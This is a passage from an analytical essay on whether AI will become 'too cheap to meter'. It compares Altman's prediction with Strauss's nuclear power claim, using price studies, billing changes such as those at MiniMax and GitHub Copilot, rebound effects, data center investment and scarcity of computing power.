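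Dichter's team wanted to know how often scientists reuse the datasets in a public archive, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. In August the job cost a little over $100. In March, reading them equally well would have cost several thousand dollars, so the team could have afforded only a sample.

Other researchers find slower declines. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the fall was almost half as large. They also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

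Du sorted models into three groups by price and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group, with no clear trend in the most expensive group. The fits are weak, and the method probably understates the decline, because a model whose price falls far enough moves into a cheaper group.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) gives the most skeptical estimate. It measures AI prices as a statistical agency might measure the prices of computers or cars, using 21,024 list prices and rating the models' abilities from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of existing models fell only about 7 percent a year. Companies seldom cut those prices and instead released better models at similar prices. Adjusted for ability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year, but this adjusted price did not fall from January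 to July 2026.

To compare these rates, suppose a job like Dichter's cost $3,000 last year and the buyer wants exactly the same quality of work today.

| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Price of the $3,000 job a year later |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cheapest model at a given overall score, per task | about $100 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks | about $230 |
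| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models only | $300 to $600 |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | about $1,800 |

The gap between $100 and $1,800 comes mostly from which models the researchers counted. Three of the estimates track the cheapest or best-value models, so they apply to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model will do. Zhu's estimate covers the whole market, including the models that such a buyer would ignore. He also assumes that the job takes the same number of tokens each year. He tried to measure the price per task as well and could not establish a decline, but he had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, and he says that he cannot test Epoch AI's result.

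Altman's claim is about what intelligence could cost, so it is fair to measure the price of the cheapest adequate model. But all these figures depend on benchmarks, and a model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine older benchmarks he could check. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but removed much of the estimated price decline under two of his three methods. Prices are still clearly falling, but the 13-fold figure is best read as a rate for tasks that resemble tests.

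### Broadband and water

The hope that digital technology would succeed where nuclear power had failed is older than ChatGPT. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued in his book *Free* (2009) that it had already achieved what Strauss promised for electricity. Processing, storage and bandwidth were getting cheaper so quickly that a company could treat the next unit of each as free. It could give its service away and make money from advertising or from a minority of paying customers.

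Malcolm Gladwell replied in The New Yorker that infrastructure still costs money. He argued that Strauss had wrongly expected a new fuel to change the whole system, when power plants and transmission lines would cost as much as ever. He applied the same reasoning to YouTube, one of Anderson's examples. Showing one more video cost almost nothing, but YouTube expected to show 75 billion that year, and analysts put its bandwidth bill at $360 million, or about half a cent per video. YouTube later became very profitable, so Anderson was right that such a business could work. Gladwell was also right that someone had to pay the bill, and advertisers did.

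Internet access is the best precedent for Altman's prediction. In the early 1990s many Americans paid for it by the hour. America Online, then the largest provider, switched to a flat monthly fee in 1996, and broadband companies mostly followed the same model. An extra hour online costs a provider very little as long as the network has room. Providers charge more for speed instead, much as the blog Atomic Insights proposed that a nuclear utility should charge for the most power a home could draw at once. The meter disappeared even though households still pay a substantial monthly bill for broadband.

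Most homes in New York City had no water meter when the city began installing them in the late 1980s, after a series of droughts. Water use has since fallen from about 1.4 billion gallons a day to around 1 billion, though better toilets and leak repairs account for part of that. Water was cheap, but finding new supplies would have been expensive, so the city wanted meters to curb waste. An AI company short of chips would have the same reason to keep charging by the token, even if each token cost very little.

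## Where the comparison between nuclear power and AI holds and where it fails

In March 2026 Altman told BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence too cheap to meter, a phrase he admitted "didn't quite work" for the energy industry. Shortly afterward he said that intelligence would become a utility, like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, records both remarks. Taken literally they conflict, because a supplier wouldn't meter something too cheap to be worth measuring. Altman seems to use Strauss's phrase loosely, to mean a supply so large and cheap that people use it without thinking about the cost.

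Critics focused more on the prospect of people being charged for the intelligence they use. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* described people unable to pay their intelligence bills and suggested that Altman might be hinting at government subsidies. That suggestion rests mostly on earlier comments, which OpenAI's executives had withdrawn, about a federal "backstop" for the company's data centers. The newsletter Disconnect argued that chatbots weaken people's ability to think, and that tech companies will then "try to sell smarts back to us".

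The worry about dependence has some basis. In October, Altman described on a podcast a day when OpenAI's coding tool went down and its staff faced the thought of programming without it (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). Customers who can't work without AI are in a weak position when its price rises. They can still change suppliers fairly easily, as Bonggolto (2026) notes in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*.

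Altman gave the most favorable reading himself at the summit. He said that when computing power is short, either OpenAI can't serve everyone or the price rises and intelligence "kind of goes to rich people". Society could also decide who gets it, but he thinks that almost always goes badly. He would rather build enough computing power to "flood the market". Charging by use is compatible with that goal as long as the price stays low.

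### Unit price or total bill

An AI bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so it can rise even when the price falls. Suppose a company uses 5 billion tokens a month at $2 per million and pays $10,000. The price then falls to 20 cents per million. The company replaces its chatbot with AI agents, which use ten times as many tokens for each task, and gives them twice as many tasks. It now uses 100 billion tokens a month and pays $20,000, twice as much as before.

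An AI agent plans its work, calls on other software and checks the results. It can use more than ten times as many tokens as a chat, according to *叫停Token排名、设定支出上限……巨头开始审视AI账单* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese article on corporate AI bills.

Economists call it the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, when a fall in price raises use so much that total spending or consumption grows. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that lower prices "lead to much more use", and he has since given an extreme example. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), the heaviest user at OpenAI consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, while the heaviest user six and a half years earlier used about 100,000. At GPT-3's original price of $60 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens would have cost $6, while 100 billion tokens at $2 per million cost $200,000.

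Some outside developers have bills that large. Zhao reports in *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机* that Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days at a cost of about $1.3 million. That is about $2.16 per million tokens. OpenAI, which he had joined, paid the bill.

Altman said in June that customers never brought up the cost of AI at the start of the year, but that it had since become a "huge issue". According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, he quoted a complaint that had become a meme: "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1." Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. Huang reports that about 95 percent of Uber's more than 5,000 engineers used AI every month, and that the company then limited each employee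 to $1,500 a month on AI coding tools.

These bills are large compared with what companies had planned, but not always compared with their other costs. If 5,000 Uber engineers all reached the limit every month, they would spend $90 million a year, less than 3% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025.

The bills also do not prove a rebound effect, because prices are only one reason why companies use more tokens. Agents became good enough to be worth running, and some employers rewarded staff for using a lot of tokens. Huang reports that Amazon employees had agents do pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking. Amazon has since scrapped the ranking.

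*白嫖AI的日子，彻底结束了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of AI models is close to 1, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 1 percent and total spending hardly changes. In the example above, a tenfold price cut would raise use tenfold and leave the bill at $10,000. The twentyfold rise would require an elasticity of about 1.3, which could still happen over several years, since companies need time to reorganize their work around a cheaper tool.

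Separating the effect of price from the effect of use would require tracking what a company pays for the same set of jobs each year. Dichter's reading of 10,000 papers became far cheaper within months, and if Uber's routine coding did too, Uber's bill rose because it bought more. It is less clear whether the extra was worth buying. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not yet clearly link higher token spending to more value for customers. Most people took Strauss to have promised low bills, and by that standard AI was not "too cheap to meter" for heavy users in 2026, even as the price of a given piece of work fell.

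### Data centers and reactors

AI companies, like nuclear utilities, have to spend enormous sums before they can sell anything. Altman said at the BlackRock summit that he had never seen another industry that needed so much infrastructure and had to commit to it so far in advance. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The total is more than 80 times the price of Vogtle's two new reactors.

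OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet cover its costs. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

Altman's plan for closing the gap depends on volume. In a July interview, summarized in Long's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training new models. Two trillion dollars a year would be about $250 for every person on Earth. He is forecasting a very low price per unit but a very large total bill, much like an electric utility's.

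The losses also raise doubts about the record of falling prices. Zhao writes that for most of the AI boom, companies sold their models below running cost to win customers. If so, investors paid for part of the price fall, and prices could rise again when they want their money back. The best evidence against this is that prices for open-weight models were also falling quickly, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Many competing firms run these models, and most can't afford losses as large as OpenAI's.

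Western reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, while a dollar buys about 49 percent more AI chip performance each year. The comparison is weakest once the equipment has been paid for, because better software can make installed chips much more productive but could not raise a reactor's output nearly as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a data center can do about three times as much work of a given quality a year later with the same machines.

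But fast improvement also makes the equipment lose value. When performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, the same performance costs about a seventh as much after five years, so the owner of older chips has to compete with rivals who paid far less. Many American reactors from the 1970s are still running. A utility that has paid off its reactor can go on selling electricity for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep buying chips.

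Falling prices could also hurt the companies paying for the data centers. Goldman Sachs expects the largest data center operators to invest about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and token use to grow 24-fold by 2030, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI拟大幅下调Token费用* (2026). If the average price per token fell tenfold over that period, revenue from tokens would rise only 2.4-fold. Altman expects the price of a given level of ability to fall that much in a single year. The investment makes sense only if customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models, or if use grows much faster than Goldman expects.

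OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Detailed accounts from the companies would help settle whether the price of a token covers the cost of producing it, including replacement chips. AI will have succeeded where the nuclear industry failed if prices keep falling once they cover that cost.

### Whether computing power will stay scarce

Altman doesn't expect the building boom to end the shortage. Li reports in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* that Altman said at Stanford in 2026 that demand might grow faster than companies could install new hardware. Each person, he said, might have ten or even a hundred agents working at once. He compared this with energy, which people would use more of if it became ten times cheaper. He said computing power will in some sense remain scarce as long as AI keeps improving.

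This is a problem for his own prediction. A company with no spare capacity can serve one customer only by turning another away, so it has reason to charge what the highest bidder will pay and to keep metering use, as New York does with its water.

Electricity gives little guidance on how better quality affects price, because a kilowatt-hour today is no better than one from 1954. AI models improve, and buyers pay extra for the best. Huang reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. At three tokens read for every one written, a ratio that reproduces Epoch AI's figures for earlier models, GPT-5.5 cost $11.25 per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o two years earlier. Roodman and Bye showed that the price of some older abilities fell several hundredfold over roughly the same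 period.

OpenAI has cut its prices since June, and both companies have released newer models. The gap between old and new models may still last, because companies keep finding ways to spend more on a single problem. Altman said on Cheeky Pint that a few years ago it was hard to get much help by spending more than a dollar on computing for one question. In 2026 OpenAI spent about $10 million on a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Huxiu's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview.

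He also imagined two companies competing at the same task, one with $10,000 to spend on computing and the other with $100,000, and thought the outcome was obvious. This example weakens his argument that abundant supply will keep intelligence from going to the rich. Cheap tokens would let everyone have a capable assistant, but where people compete, as in lawsuits or financial markets, the side that can afford more tokens would keep its advantage whatever tokens cost.

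For many other tasks, a model eventually becomes good enough. Once it can summarize a contract accurately, for example, a better model adds little. How customers divide their spending between the newest models and older ones would therefore be a good indicator of whether scarcity will last. If customers increasingly settle for last year's abilities, shortages should ease and flat fees should become practical. If most spending keeps going to the newest models, Altman will probably be right about scarcity, and AI companies will keep charging by usage.

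### Who wants the meter gone

On Cheeky Pint in October 2026, Altman talked about ending per-token billing, in a segment the podcast titled "Token pricing is fake". According to Huxiu's summary, OpenAI had planned to charge a single price for each task with its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padded answers made that more expensive, because they did not want a price whose basis they couldn't see.

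Charging by the task would have changed the unit on the meter, but a customer with twice as many tasks would still have paid more. Charging by results also needs a meter. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. This moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the seller, but someone still has to count the completed tasks.

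Other customers have objected to token-based billing. On June 1, 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax switched its coding plans from a fixed number of requests to an allowance of tokens. One subscriber reported getting about 1,500 requests in five hours before the change and 300 to 500 afterwards, according to DoNews' *MiniMax“变相涨价”，用户究竟在不满什么？* (2026), and others complained publicly or asked for refunds. MiniMax's customers were losing a generous deal, so their protest doesn't contradict Altman's account. In both cases, customers seem to have wanted predictable bills.

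A flat fee encourages heavy use. After America Online switched to one, its members' average time online rose from 7 hours a month to 23, and many got busy signals. Michael Parekh, who followed the company as an analyst, describes this in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 4)* (2026). In 1998 America Online raised its monthly price from $19.95 to $21.95, and its chief executive, Steve Case, explained that "Each additional minute our members spend online adds to our cost." OpenAI had the same problem with its $200 monthly plan. In January 2025 Sam Altman said the company was losing money on the plan because people used it more than expected, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (2025).

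An agent makes the problem worse because it can keep working after its owner goes to bed. In 2026 several companies tightened their billing for heavy users while keeping flat fees or free service for ordinary ones:

- Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, moved fully to token-based billing on June 1, according to Jiqizhixin's *「Token末日」来了！AI正迎来一场定价海啸*. Some of its models cost 60 times as much per token as others.
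- Anthropic closed its flat-fee plans to heavy use by other companies' agents in April, Parekh writes, and began charging for its top model by use in July.
- OpenAI, by Parekh's account, was halving its prices per token in October while selling monthly plans for $8 to $500 and introducing advertisements.
- Google offers AI summaries in its search results to more than 2.5 billion people a month, and advertisers pay for them.

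Parekh expects "good enough" AI that is free or sold for a flat fee to beat metered AI, as America Online beat its metered rival CompuServe. This is plausible for consumers, most of whom have never paid by the token, but much less certain for companies. Broadband providers could stop charging by usage because one person can spend only so many hours online, but nothing comparable limits the number of agents a company can run. A seller that profitably offered companies unlimited agents for a flat fee would be the best evidence that intelligence had become too cheap to meter.

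### Strauss and Altman as forecasters

Altman has a stronger motive to exaggerate than Strauss had. His company sells the product he makes predictions about, and it needs investors to pay for its data centers years in advance. Strauss promoted nuclear power and was chairman of the AEC when he made his prediction, but the agency did not sell electricity to households, and he offered the prediction as his own opinion. It was about what the next generation would enjoy, so nobody could have proved him wrong for decades.

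Altman, by contrast, has given numbers. Anyone with a list of prices and benchmark scores can test his claim that prices fall tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye estimate a slightly faster fall, and Zhu estimates a much slower one. The claim has therefore held up fairly well for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but poorly for the average price.

His other figures are harder to check. At the BlackRock summit he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in the 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, though he allowed that it might have taken a little longer. That is about 180-fold a year, far more than his own general rule. He did not say which problem he meant. In October he bet that a year after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI could produce it again for a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI could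 settle that bet by repeating the work and publishing the cost.

None of these tests applies to "too cheap to meter" itself, because Altman has not given a price or a year for it. His remarks about scarcity also suit a company that is raising money for data centers. His admission in June that customers were complaining about their bills is easier to take at face value, because it did nothing to help him sell tokens.
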